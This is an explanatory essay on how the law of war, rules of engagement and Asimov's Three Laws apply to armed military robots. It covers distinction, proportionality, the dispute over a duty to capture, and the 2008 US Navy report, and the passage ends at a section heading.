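# The laws of war and rules of engagement as rules for military robots

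## What the law of war permits, what rules of engagement add, and where Asimov's laws conflict

Armed forces use robots to scout, haul supplies, clear explosives and sometimes shoot. Some armed robots fire only when a person tells them to, while autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Two bodies of rules already govern the soldiers who do this work. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, is the international law on how the parties to a conflict may fight. Rules of engagement are orders from a state's own military authorities on when, where and how its forces may or must use force. Since the 2000s, engineers and ethicists have proposed that robots should follow both. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argued that it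 seemed enough to program a robot to comply with the two sets of rules, without first solving the problem of a truly ethical machine, although they added that compliance might be harder to achieve than it sounds.

The better-known rules for robots are the Three Laws that Isaac Asimov set out, in order of priority, in his short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to "injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

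If the commander of an infantry company with such a robot orders a lawful attack on an enemy trench, a human soldier who carries out the order and kills the men in the trench commits no crime. The robot has to refuse, because obeying would injure human beings and the First Law overrides the Second. Standing aside while its own side attacked would also break the First Law, whose inaction clause forbids a robot to let human beings come to harm, so the robot would have a reason to get in the way. Asimov's laws have other defects, but this one is enough to rule them out for a combat robot, and it appears when the machine works exactly as intended.

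Replacing Asimov's First Law with the law of war settles whether a robot's users may have it kill an enemy soldier, but not whether they must or whether the robot can tell an enemy soldier from anybody else. Writers on military robots often treat these three questions as one.

### The treaty rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and applies mainly to wars between states. Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces other than medical personnel and chaplains are combatants, who have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. A combatant who kills an enemy combatant within the rules is therefore not a murderer, and if the enemy captures him he becomes a prisoner of war. The enemy may also attack him, on the usual reading even while he sleeps or walks to the latrine. Article 43 does not require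 him to kill. Any duty to shoot comes from his orders and his own country's military law, and lawyers dispute whether he must capture an enemy rather than kill him when he could do so safely.

The central rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except those who take a direct part in hostilities, who lose protection for as long as they do so. A farmer who fires a mortar at dusk is a lawful target while he is firing it and is protected again when he is back in his field the next morning, though lawyers argue about exactly when his participation begins and ends. The same article prohibits attacks with any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military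 objective, which is particularly relevant to autonomous weapons.

Under Article 52, an object may be attacked only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge can stop meeting both conditions within days if the army that needed it leaves, so a stored list of target types can become wrong within days of an engineer loading it.

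Article 50 requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough, so a programmer will not find a confidence threshold for a classifier in the text. Few lawyers would read the articles as requiring certainty, because hardly anyone could then ever fire.

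A combatant can also stop being a lawful target. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The protection applies if the attacker recognises that a person is hors de combat or should have recognised it in the circumstances. An attacker who uses a weapon that cannot detect raised hands would therefore have trouble arguing, as a defence, that the weapon did not detect a surrender.

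Article 42 forbids attacking a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress at any point during the descent, but it does not protect paratroopers. The two may look almost identical to a camera, and the legal difference between them depends on what happened to the aircraft. Article 37 also allows the enemy to make recognition harder. It prohibits perfidy, such as killing an adversary after feigning surrender or civilian status, but permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation. An army may therefore legally try to fool a robot's target profile, the sensor pattern of shape, heat, radar signal or movement that the machine treats as a target.

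Proportionality concerns civilians who are not the target of an attack but may be harmed by it. Article 51(5)(b) bans an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that an attacker can expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Two features of the rule cause most of the difficulty for machines. First, it requires a forecast of both harm and advantage, so the actual number of deaths does not by itself decide whether the attack was lawful. Second, the treaty provides no common unit for weighing civilian deaths against, for example, the destruction of an ammunition dump, although some militaries have set numerical limits on civilian deaths as a matter of policy.

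Article 57 turns all this into a list of precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances prevent it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If it becomes apparent after launch that the target is not military, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. When nobody can recall the weapon, either the machine's own behaviour must fulfil this last duty or the people who release it must do so beforehand, by choosing when and where to release it.

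The law of war is looser than Asimov's First Law. It permits the deliberate killing of combatants. It also tolerates the foreseen killing of civilians, within the limit of proportionality, so a robot programmed never to harm a civilian would follow a stricter rule than the law requires. The First Law and the law of war come closest on the wounded and prisoners, whom neither allows a robot to attack.

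By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. These states are still bound by custom, the unwritten international law that grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that distinction is a customary principle that all states must observe, and the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 2005 study that proportionality and precautions bind everyone too. There is less agreement on some of the details. The Pentagon used to deny in its law-of-war manual that custom contained any presumption of civilian status. It revised the manual in July 2023, and American commanders must now presume that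 people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### What rules of engagement add

*Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter, cites an early example from Bunker Hill in 1775, when Continental soldiers were ordered to hold their fire until they could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. The order was a commander's instruction to his own men about when to start firing, and had nothing to do with international law. Modern rules of engagement still mainly serve this purpose, though they are much longer and usually secret.

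One of them, the US Standing Rules of Engagement of 2005, is largely public. The Department of Defense (2023) released it with parts blacked out in response to a freedom-of-information request. *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, still cites that edition. The Secretary of Defense approves the rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders at every level then tailor them to the mission using what the document calls supplemental measures. A commander may tighten the rules he receives but must report the restriction up the chain to the Secretary. Some specified actions need the Secretary's approval.

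Other countries do this differently, and the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers an unclassified menu of rules that any of them could use. Drafters fill in blanks in some rules, such as rule 30A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces within an area that the drafter specifies. Rule 31A requires soldiers to identify a target by eye, with or without binoculars, and neighbouring rules allow a chosen combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals or an electronic friend-or-foe query. Drafters also choose between opposing rules, such as 23A, which prohibits warning shots outside self-defence, and 23D, which permits them.

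The two documents have opposite defaults. The American rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that no one has restricted. Under the Sanremo scheme, a commander must assume he has no authority to do anything the rules leave out, except act in self-defence. The difference is largely a matter of drafting style for a human officer, but in software the default determines what the machine does in every situation its programmers failed to foresee.

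Rules of engagement change from mission to mission because they carry policy as well as law. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, they pass guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense down to units, control the transition from peacetime to combat, and help commanders plan. A government may want no civilian deaths in an operation, or may want to keep its ships well away from a neighbour's coast. On a disaster-relief mission, the first decision may be whether the troops carry weapons. Cole and colleagues advise commanders to keep reassessing the rules as the threat, the intelligence and the enemy's tactics shift. The rules can permit much less than the law of war does, but never more. A robot built to follow them would need an update whenever headquarters changed the rules, and its users would need some assurance that the update had arrived.

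The most important distinction in the rules is between targeting people for the group they belong to and targeting them for what they do. The first is called status-based targeting. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, American troops may attack its members on sight. In conduct-based targeting, troops may attack someone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. The Department of Defense defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces or other designated people and property, including force used directly to impede the forces' mission. It defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force, where "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous.

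Neither document gives a conclusive list of actions that show hostile intent, though this is where a rule-writer would most want one. Under the American rules, no list can define hostile intent in all cases, and commanders must use their best judgment. Many of the examples that follow are blacked out. Cole and colleagues look for both capability and intention. Their indicators include aiming a weapon, adopting an attack profile, closing to within range and failing to respond to a challenge. Each may show hostile intent, depending on the circumstances. Sensors can detect most of these indicators but cannot establish the circumstances as easily.

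Rules of engagement can also require force. Under the American rules, a unit commander has both the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Cole and colleagues note that some nations treat unit self-defence as an obligation and others only as a right, and that some let higher authority limit even the right. Proportionality also has a second meaning in self-defence, where it limits the nature, duration and scope of force to what the threat requires. Both documents warn against confusing this with the rule on civilian harm in attacks. A software module labelled "proportionality" could implement one meaning correctly and still be useless for the other.

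Cole and colleagues also reduce an attack to a model checklist of eleven steps, each with an instruction to proceed, go back or stop. The checklist looks much like a computer program. The second step is to check whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, which a computer could do by looking it up. The tenth is to judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and the flowchart leaves that judgment to the reader. Even the final box, which permits the attack, includes an instruction to keep watching and to reassess if anything changes.

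### A car at a checkpoint

A soldier is guarding a checkpoint during a war. A car comes towards him faster than the others have. He can see a driver and perhaps a second person, neither in uniform.

Under the law of war, the soldier must presume that the driver is a civilian, because nothing marks him as a combatant. The driver loses his protection if he is taking a direct part in hostilities by driving a bomb at the checkpoint, but not if he is late for work or his brakes have failed. The soldier must do what is feasible to find out which it is. With the car two hundred metres away, that may mean shouting, firing a flare and watching for a few seconds. If the driver is an attacker and the passenger is his kidnapped nephew, the soldier must include the boy's death in the proportionality assessment, along with the risk to anyone in the queue behind. If the car stops and the driver gets out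 with his hands up, a soldier who sees a clear surrender may not shoot him, even if he was planning an attack a moment earlier.

The rules of engagement give the soldier more practical guidance, probably in a short version on a card. First he needs to know whether the people in the car belong to a declared hostile force. If he has positively identified them as members, he may fire without waiting for a threat. Usually he cannot tell, so he has to look for a hostile act or hostile intent. Cole and colleagues describe a graduated response for when time allows, starting with presence, then spoken and visual warnings, then physical and non-lethal force, and finally lethal weapons. Soldiers can also use barriers and, where the rules permit, warning shots. These measures give the soldier more time and more evidence, since a driver who ignores a barrier, a signal and a warning shot looks more dangerous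 than one who ignores only a signal.

But a driver who misunderstands the signal, or who panics at the shot and accelerates, looks the same as a bomber. The standard in both documents is an assessment of the facts and circumstances known at the time, and Cole and colleagues ask for a reasonable belief that an attack is imminent. A soldier who mistakes such a driver for a bomber can therefore meet the standard and still kill an innocent man.

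If the soldier meets the same car on a peacekeeping operation, there may be no declared hostile force, and he can then fire only on the basis of the occupants' conduct, not their status. The distinction also matters if the car brakes, turns and drives off. If the soldier was acting in self-defence, his authority to fire ends when the threat does, and he may pursue only if the people in the car go on committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent. If he has recognised them as members of a declared hostile force in wartime, he may in principle fire at them as they retreat. The sensor record of the departing car could be the same in both cases, because it doesn't show whether headquarters has declared a force hostile or whether the people in the car belong to it.

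In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman imagine a weapon built for use in a city full of civilians and programmed to target whoever is firing and is probably hostile. It has a passable test for a hostile act but may have no way to take account of the civilians around the shooter, so it omits proportionality altogether. They expect the United States and its allies to regard such a weapon as unlawful, and they say such weapons are much easier to build than lawful ones. That seems right, and it is a reason for caution about any claim that a robot "follows the rules of engagement", since it may follow only the one rule its makers could encode.

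### Who has to comply

These rules bind people and states rather than machines. Cole and colleagues write that the law of war obliges "both nations and individuals". Article 57 places its duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. Article 43 requires armed forces to have a responsible command and a disciplinary system that enforces the law, but a court martial cannot punish a robot. States' obligations begin well before any fighting. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a party that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Anderson and Waxman want every state to apply such reviews to autonomous weapons, with special scrutiny for those that choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) pointed out that these reviews are harder to carry out for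 autonomous systems. A lawyer can review an ordinary shell using its blast radius, but must know how reliably an autonomous system behaves, which may take technical expertise or simulations that weapons reviews had not previously required.

A robot has no legal duties, so it cannot literally obey the law of war. When engineers and journalists talk of robots that do, the phrase is shorthand for a weapon that behaves predictably enough, in the place and for the time its users have chosen, for those users to meet their own duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution when they send it out. If it fires on a surrendering soldier, the legal questions concern the conduct of the people who designed, approved and released it, and of the state they serve.

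## Whether soldiers and robots must kill combatants they could capture

The law of war allows a soldier to kill enemy combatants, but the treaties do not require him to, so a robot programmed with that law would not have to shoot every enemy soldier it found. Additional Protocol I regulates attacks, but no article obliges anyone to make one, so an army that never fired a shot would comply with all of the Protocol's rules on targeting.

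American doctrine also describes attacks on combatants as permitted. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), as revised in December 2016, combatants "may be made the object of attack" at all times. The department gives two reasons: an attacker may attribute an armed force's hostile intent to each of its members, and a commander can move a cook or a clerk into a combat role at any time. These reasons explain why even a sleeping soldier is a lawful target, but they don't create a duty to shoot him.

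A robot can comply with a rule that only specifies when firing is lawful by firing at every lawful target or by never firing at all. The choice between these has to come from outside the law of war, and in practice it comes from the mission and its orders. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software module that checks each proposed lethal action against encoded rules, therefore has separate sets of constraints for what the rules forbid and what they require.

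### Where a duty to fight comes from

The most common source of a duty to kill such combatants is an order. In Iraq in 2003, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had a card summarising their rules of engagement, which the Department of Defense quotes in a footnote to the manual. One rule on the card was to fire at all members of forces declared hostile, and a later one was that soldiers "may" fire immediately on any force they knew to be hostile. In one of the card's worked examples, an unarmed enemy soldier sees the American and only stares at him. The prescribed response is to shoot, because the man belongs to a hostile force and is a lawful target. That reason explains why the American is allowed to shoot, but the instruction to do so came from the division.

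The duty of unit self-defence in the American rules of engagement is narrower, because it applies only in response to a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. An enemy who is asleep or has not noticed anyone does not trigger it.

Military criminal law backs the orders. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, lists nine kinds of misbehaviour before the enemy, including running away, cowardly conduct and causing false alarms. A court martial may punish any of them with death. The eighth kind comes closest in American law to a duty to kill. It covers a member of the armed forces who "willfully fails to do his utmost to encounter, engage, capture, or destroy" enemy troops or equipment "which it is his duty so to encounter, engage, capture, or destroy".

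The last part of that clause limits the rest, because a soldier commits the offence only if an order or his post had already given him the duty he failed in. The clause also lists capture alongside destruction, so a soldier whose task is to take a prisoner does his duty by taking one. The ninth offence, failing to give all practicable help to friendly troops in battle, may in practice require a soldier to fight when his comrades are in trouble, but it does not mention killing either.

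A robot cannot commit any of these offences, but the officer who sends it can. If his superiors have ordered him to hold a bridge and he deliberately leaves it to a machine that he has set never to fire, he may face a charge under Article 99, although he would not have broken the law of war.

### The dispute over needless killing

Scholars in this field disagree about whether the law of war sometimes forbids killing a combatant who is still a lawful target when the attacker could just as easily capture him. None of them has to show that the law requires killing.

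The current debate began in 2009 with *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to when civilians lose their protection from attack. Section IX also limits the force an attacker may use against anyone who lacks protection, including soldiers. Under the guide, this force "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. The ICRC admitted that no treaty provision expressly regulates the amount of force against a lawful target. It derived the limit from the general principles of military necessity, which permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit, and humanity, which forbids suffering and destruction beyond that.

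According to the ICRC, soldiers are not entitled to kill an enemy without further thought just because he lacks protection from attack, but they don't have to capture him regardless of circumstances either. The ICRC expected this limit on killing to make little difference in a large battle and much more where an army controls the ground and is after particular people. In one of its examples, a rebel commander takes off his uniform, leaves his weapons behind and visits relatives in government territory. He is still a lawful target, but the police may be able to arrest him. The ICRC also accepted that forces can hardly be required to take extra risks, for themselves or for civilians, to capture an armed enemy alive.

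Many military lawyers nevertheless disliked section IX. The ICRC had consulted experts for several years, and by its own account the section remained "highly controversial" among them. Some thought lethal force was lawful only when capture was impossible, while others insisted that there was no duty to capture. In *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Michael Schmitt (2010) recalled that he had taken part throughout and was among the experts who withdrew their names after seeing the final draft. The ICRC then published the guidance without naming the participants.

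The fiercest critic of the ICRC's theory was W. Hays Parks, a US colonel and military lawyer, who called it "flawed beyond repair" in a 2010 article subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". In a 1989 Army memorandum, which the Department of Defense cites in its manual, Parks had already written that combatants are liable to attack at any time or place, whatever they are doing. The ICRC had relied on a statement by its former vice-president Jean Pictet that a soldier who can be captured should not be wounded, and one who can be stopped by wounding should not be killed. Critics, led by Parks, replied that this was one man's idea, that governments had rejected it in the 1970s, and that it had gone unused until the ICRC revived it.

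In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, tried to give Pictet's idea a better legal foundation. His version of the rule forbids only manifestly unnecessary killings, where capture would work as well and would not endanger the attackers. In one of his examples, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned and shoots him in the head, although the soldiers could easily seize him. In another, a fighter with a handgun is sitting at the bottom of a well, with no food and no rope. The platoon above is in no hurry, but its commander has three grenades dropped on the fighter.

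Goodman gives two arguments for his conclusion. The first rests on Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". He argues from the drafting history that states understood this ban to cover needless death. A 1973 expert report put the point in almost the same words as Pictet, and the ICRC presented much the same reading to governments while they were negotiating the treaty.

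The second route is the definition of hors de combat in Article 41, which includes anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". Earlier treaties protected soldiers who were "captured" and, from 1949, those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. Goodman reads the 1977 wording as another widening, so that protection can begin before a soldier is physically seized. The ICRC's commentary on the article supports this reading by including cases where ground troops have such superior firepower that an opponent is at their mercy and they can force him to stop fighting. This route has heavier consequences, because a person who is hors de combat is immune from any attack and killing him wilfully is a war crime, whereas Goodman thinks a breach of the first rule need not be a crime.

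Both arguments depend on broad readings of short phrases. Goodman concedes that no treaty provision except Article 35 expressly sets such a limit, and that Article 57 explicitly requires attackers to choose the option that spares civilians but contains nothing similar for combatants. Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), also showed that Goodman had omitted part of a quotation. Goodman cited the legal scholar Henri Meyrowitz's phrase "superfluous deaths" as support, but the omitted words referred to a passage in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 about weapons that make the death of disabled men inevitable. A ban on such weapons does not obviously apply to a soldier who shoots an enemy with an ordinary rifle instead of capturing him.

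Heller's point removes one source of support for the rule, but Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*, objected to the rule as a whole. They argued that the law of war lets a soldier use lethal force as a first resort against an identified enemy until that enemy is hors de combat. They added on the legal website Lawfare that Goodman's evidence comes mostly from commentators, whereas states are bound by what they agreed to. This is a serious problem for Goodman, because a commentary can explain an ambiguous text but cannot supply a rule that the negotiators left out.

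What armies do doesn't settle whether the law requires them to capture combatants when they can. Armies often prefer to take prisoners because they can question them. John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2011 that capturing a suspected terrorist was the administration's "unqualified preference" whenever it was possible. Critics of the ICRC regard such statements as policy, not evidence of a legal duty. Goodman answers that the critics have not produced states claiming a right to kill needlessly. Both observations can be true, since armies would show the same restraint with or without a legal duty.

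Israel's Supreme Court came closest to stating the rule as law. In its December 2006 judgment on the army's targeted killings, it held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed". The court accepted that arrest may be impossible, or so dangerous to the soldiers that the law does not require it, but held that the army must always consider it. Goodman points out that this goes further than the ICRC, because only a danger "so great" excuses the soldiers, which implies that they must accept a smaller one. His argument is weaker when he treats the judgment as a ruling about combatants. The sentence concerns civilians who have lost their protection, and the court thought arrest especially practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area, a very different situation from facing an enemy soldier in a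 trench.

The American manual's general rule on attacking combatants contains no comparable limit. It requires only that they not be hors de combat, and the wounded qualify for that status only if they are "wholly disabled from fighting". *Hors De Combat*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, proposes replacing this phrase with the wording of Article 41, which requires only that wounds leave a person incapable of defending himself. The paper describes a wounded soldier who has lost his weapon and is dressing his injuries. Most people asked about the case judge him out of the fight if he is an American, but would keep shooting if he is an enemy.

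The two camps are closer in practice than the tone of the debate suggests. In *Wound, capture, or kill*, Schmitt (2013) replied to Goodman that the law contains no duty to wound or capture instead of killing, and that soldiers rarely have a chance to wound an enemy safely on a battlefield. But he would treat an enemy whom soldiers have effectively captured as hors de combat, even if they have not yet taken hold of him. He expected this often to produce the same results as Goodman's view through different legal reasoning, as it probably would for the commander in the shower. During the ICRC's consultations, no expert claimed that soldiers had to run increased risks to save an enemy's life, or that they could lawfully kill him where there was manifestly no military need. The cases between those two points remained in dispute, and most of them depend on the danger to the soldier.

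### When the attacker has no life to lose

A robot changes that part of the calculation. An enemy who fires at a machine can destroy equipment, which the army can replace. The machine can therefore go closer than a sensible soldier would, call on a man to give up, and wait to see what he does, even if he starts by shooting at it. Its users could also have it try something short of a bullet, such as blocking a doorway or dazzling him with a light. (Tear gas is not available, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids riot-control agents as a method of warfare.)

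How much it matters legally that a robot can attack without risk to a soldier depends on why one thinks killing combatants is lawful. The Department of Defense, Parks, and Corn and colleagues all hold that the authority to kill comes from the enemy's membership of a hostile force. Danger to the attacker is not part of this justification, which is why American troops may shoot an enemy combatant in his sleep. On this view, a robot's users have the same permission to kill as an infantryman.

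On the ICRC's or Goodman's view, killing was usually necessary because of the danger to the attackers. Without that danger, many more killings become manifestly unnecessary, so an army that sends robots may have to take prisoners where an army of riflemen would not. The rule doesn't have to change for this to happen, because it has always depended on the circumstances.

The same reasoning applies to self-defence. A soldier at a checkpoint who fires at a speeding car can argue that waiting another two seconds might have killed him. If a robot stands there alone, waiting puts only the robot at risk, which seems a good reason for its users to make it wait. Under the American rules, a commander may still let it shoot first, because those rules allow force to defend designated property as well as people. He may also have a practical reason to do so, since an enemy who learns that the robots never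 defend themselves can walk up and destroy them.

But a robot is seldom the only thing at risk. If it is clearing a house ahead of six soldiers and waits while a man reaches for a switch, the soldiers may die because of the delay. The ICRC's exemption from extra risk covers the whole operating force and the surrounding civilians, so it applies fully in that house. A robot may therefore need to shoot quickly to protect others, even though it has no life of its own to lose.

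It is less clear whether saving time or equipment can justify killing someone who could be captured. The British definition of military necessity, which the ICRC quotes with approval, aims at the enemy's submission at the earliest possible moment and with "the minimum expenditure of life and resources", and robots are resources. Goodman leaves open how far such costs can justify a killing, but suggests that the attacker may need a definite military advantage, not mere convenience. In one of his examples, ten soldiers shoot an unarmed man who will not come quietly, because walking back to camp with a prisoner would be slower. If that is unlawful, shooting a man to spare a robot minor damage must be too. Shooting him to save the army's only working robot on the morning of an attack is a more difficult case, and none of these writers explains how to weigh the loss of a machine against an enemy's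 life.

The law of war already forbids some ways of killing that would be safer for the attackers. Goodman mentions poison, which is banned outright even though it might clear a trench at less risk to the attackers than an assault. So the added risk of restraint is not by itself a reason to think that no rule requires it.

The biggest practical obstacle to capture by robots is handling the prisoners. Somebody has to search a captured man, disarm him, treat his wounds and take him to the rear, and an armed robot can do hardly any of this. It can hold him at gunpoint until people arrive, if he cooperates and if people are coming. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of unusual conditions of combat must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. A commander who sends a robot to capture a man could therefore be legally required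 to release him, and the man might fight again the next day.

Goodman considers a version of the rule that would put the duty mainly on planners rather than on soldiers in the heat of battle. Planners would be at fault, for example, if they sent troops to clear an unarmed crowd with only machine guns, because the troops would have no lawful way to do it. For robots, the duty would fall on whoever decided to equip the machine with only a gun. It might also fall on whoever sent it out with no soldiers near enough to collect a prisoner.

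Governments can have reasons to prefer killing to capture. Goodman quotes an American official who said in 2010 that there was "nowhere to put" captured militants, and other officials who admitted that the lack of detention options encouraged killing. Armed robots remove the danger of capturing someone, but they don't solve the legal, diplomatic and detention problems that follow.

### One sentry, met twice

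A patrol has orders to destroy a radio mast behind enemy lines before dawn. A single sentry stands on the path with a rifle on his shoulder, facing the other way. The two countries are at war, he is in uniform, and no civilians are nearby.

The soldier at the head of the patrol may shoot the sentry. On the American view, the sentry's uniform is enough to justify shooting him, and the soldier need not call on him to surrender. The ICRC and Goodman would ask whether the soldier could capture him instead, but an armed man who turns round or shouts could get the whole patrol killed, and neither would require the soldier to take that risk. Schmitt sees no duty to capture, and the sentry has not already been effectively captured. The Israeli judgment does not cover him because he is not a civilian, and even if it did, the danger would probably excuse the soldier from attempting an arrest.

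Whether the soldier must shoot the sentry depends on his orders. If he can reach the mast by another path, the law of war allows him to go around the sentry. If there is no other path and he deliberately refuses to deal with the sentry, Article 99 may apply to him, though he could fulfil his duty by overpowering the sentry instead of shooting him.

The views differ if the sentry has leaned his rifle against a tree and walked off to a stream, and four soldiers with rifles have silently surrounded him. The ICRC would have them take him alive if they can do so without extra risk. Goodman would add that he may already be hors de combat, and Schmitt might agree because the soldiers have effectively captured him. Under the American manual he remains a target until he is hors de combat, so whether the soldiers may kill him depends on when that status begins.

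Now suppose the patrol sends a robot up the path first, a tracked vehicle with a machine gun and a loudspeaker, and waits five hundred metres behind it. If the robot calls on the sentry to surrender, he may radio the garrison instead, and it will come looking for the patrol. The robot doesn't need to protect itself, but calling for surrender would still endanger the ten people behind it. The robot's users may therefore have it shoot whenever the soldier would have been allowed to.

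Some of these lawyers would answer differently if the robot were alone, its mission were to watch the road, and it had no need for secrecy. On the American view, its users may still have it kill the sentry. The ICRC and Goodman would object if a squad could get there in ten minutes and the sentry, on hearing the loudspeaker, stood still and obeyed. That may well amount to surrender, and then everyone would object to killing him, provided the machine or its operator could recognise the surrender.

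If no squad can come, the choice is between killing the sentry and leaving him at his post. Pictet's maxim is of limited help here. It ranks capture above wounding and wounding above killing, but all three put the enemy out of action, and leaving him at his post does not. Goodman's version would therefore seem to allow the shot. Oddly, an army could then gain freedom to kill by building robots that cannot take prisoners, unless the planners' duty prevents this. The commander does not have to wait for lawyers to settle the question, because he can order the robot to hold its fire and report, and neither side in the dispute could say that he had broken the law of war.

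## The 2008 US Navy report that replaced Asimov's laws with the laws of war

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, paid for *Autonomous Military Robotics*, and Lin and colleagues delivered it in December 2008. A robot that always acts rightly may be impossible, so they aimed for one that would break the law of war less often than human soldiers do. They thought this a low standard, and a year later, in *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence. About a tenth of the soldiers and Marines admitted mistreating a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour.

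To find rules for such a robot, Lin and colleagues asked whether anyone could program the main theories of ethics into it. In top-down methods, engineers write general principles into the software, and the robot applies them to each case. Asimov's laws are the best-known example.

### The defects of Asimov's laws

Asimov knew his laws were faulty, since he built most of his robot stories on their faults. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as thought experiments in engineering and sorted the faults into types. Lin and colleagues discuss several of the same faults and add examples from the battlefield.

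Asimov's laws rank a robot's duties but not the people who give it orders. If two people give it contradictory orders, the Second Law gives both orders equal weight. Clarke thought that a robot would have to notice such a deadlock and then choose arbitrarily. An army's chain of command is a better way to resolve the conflict, but it is incompatible with Asimov's laws because they give a robot's owner no more authority than anyone else. Even an enemy soldier could order the robot to go home, because he is a human being. Clarke similarly pointed out that an intruder could disable a robotic security guard by telling it to wait.

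The First Law also fails when the robot does not know that it is causing harm. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot that brings someone a glass of water full of dangerous bacteria. In his novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), Asimov reworded the law so that a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being. But a murderer could still have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, and none of them would know enough to refuse.

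The law of war handles both problems better. It judges attackers by what they could feasibly have found out, and a commander who plans an attack cannot escape his duties by splitting the task. But the difficulty returns when a programmer puts the rules into a single machine. If one drone finds a target, a second relays its position and a third drops the bomb, the third can check only what the others send it.

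The clause about inaction causes a different problem. A robot that must not let humans come to harm might keep people away from X-ray machines because of a small risk of cancer, and it could be so busy preventing minor risks that it never did its job. In Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep rescuing workers from fairly harmless doses of radiation, so officials obtain robots without the clause. A robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight towards a man, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. In Lin and colleagues' military version, a robot starts an automatic firing sequence and then sees a non-combatant wander into the line of fire. It could stop shooting, but the shortened law does not require it to. The law of war partly fills this gap by requiring attackers to suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

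In 1985 Asimov put a Zeroth Law above the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm, and it lets the robot harm individuals if that is the only way to comply. Lin and colleagues ask how a robot could tell that humanity was in danger. A mistake about this would be disastrous in a weapon, because a robot that wrongly concluded that an enemy victory threatened humanity would have no reason to spare anyone, including civilians. Lin and colleagues reject the same reasoning in humans when they discuss total war, the doctrine that a just cause permits any means. The law of war has no such exception and sets the same limits for both sides, whichever is in the right.

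Other writers added laws. The novelist Lyuben Dilov required a robot to establish its identity as a robot in all cases. The most elaborate set is Clarke's, published in January 1994 in the second half of his article. It keeps the Zeroth Law and adds a Meta-Law, under which a robot may act only if the laws govern its actions. Robots must also obey and protect the robots placed above them, and perform their programmed duties unless a higher law forbids it. Finally, they may not help make any robot that is not subject to the same laws.

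Clarke was mostly spelling out rules that Asimov's stories had taken for granted, although Lin and colleagues describe his work as an attempt to fix Asimov's laws. He warned that the added complexity would make the existing problems worse and create new ones, and he concluded that "it is not possible to reliably constrain the behavior of robots" by devising a set of rules. He thought many of the weaknesses would affect any code of conduct for robots, which would include one based on the law of war.

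### The objection that no repair can meet

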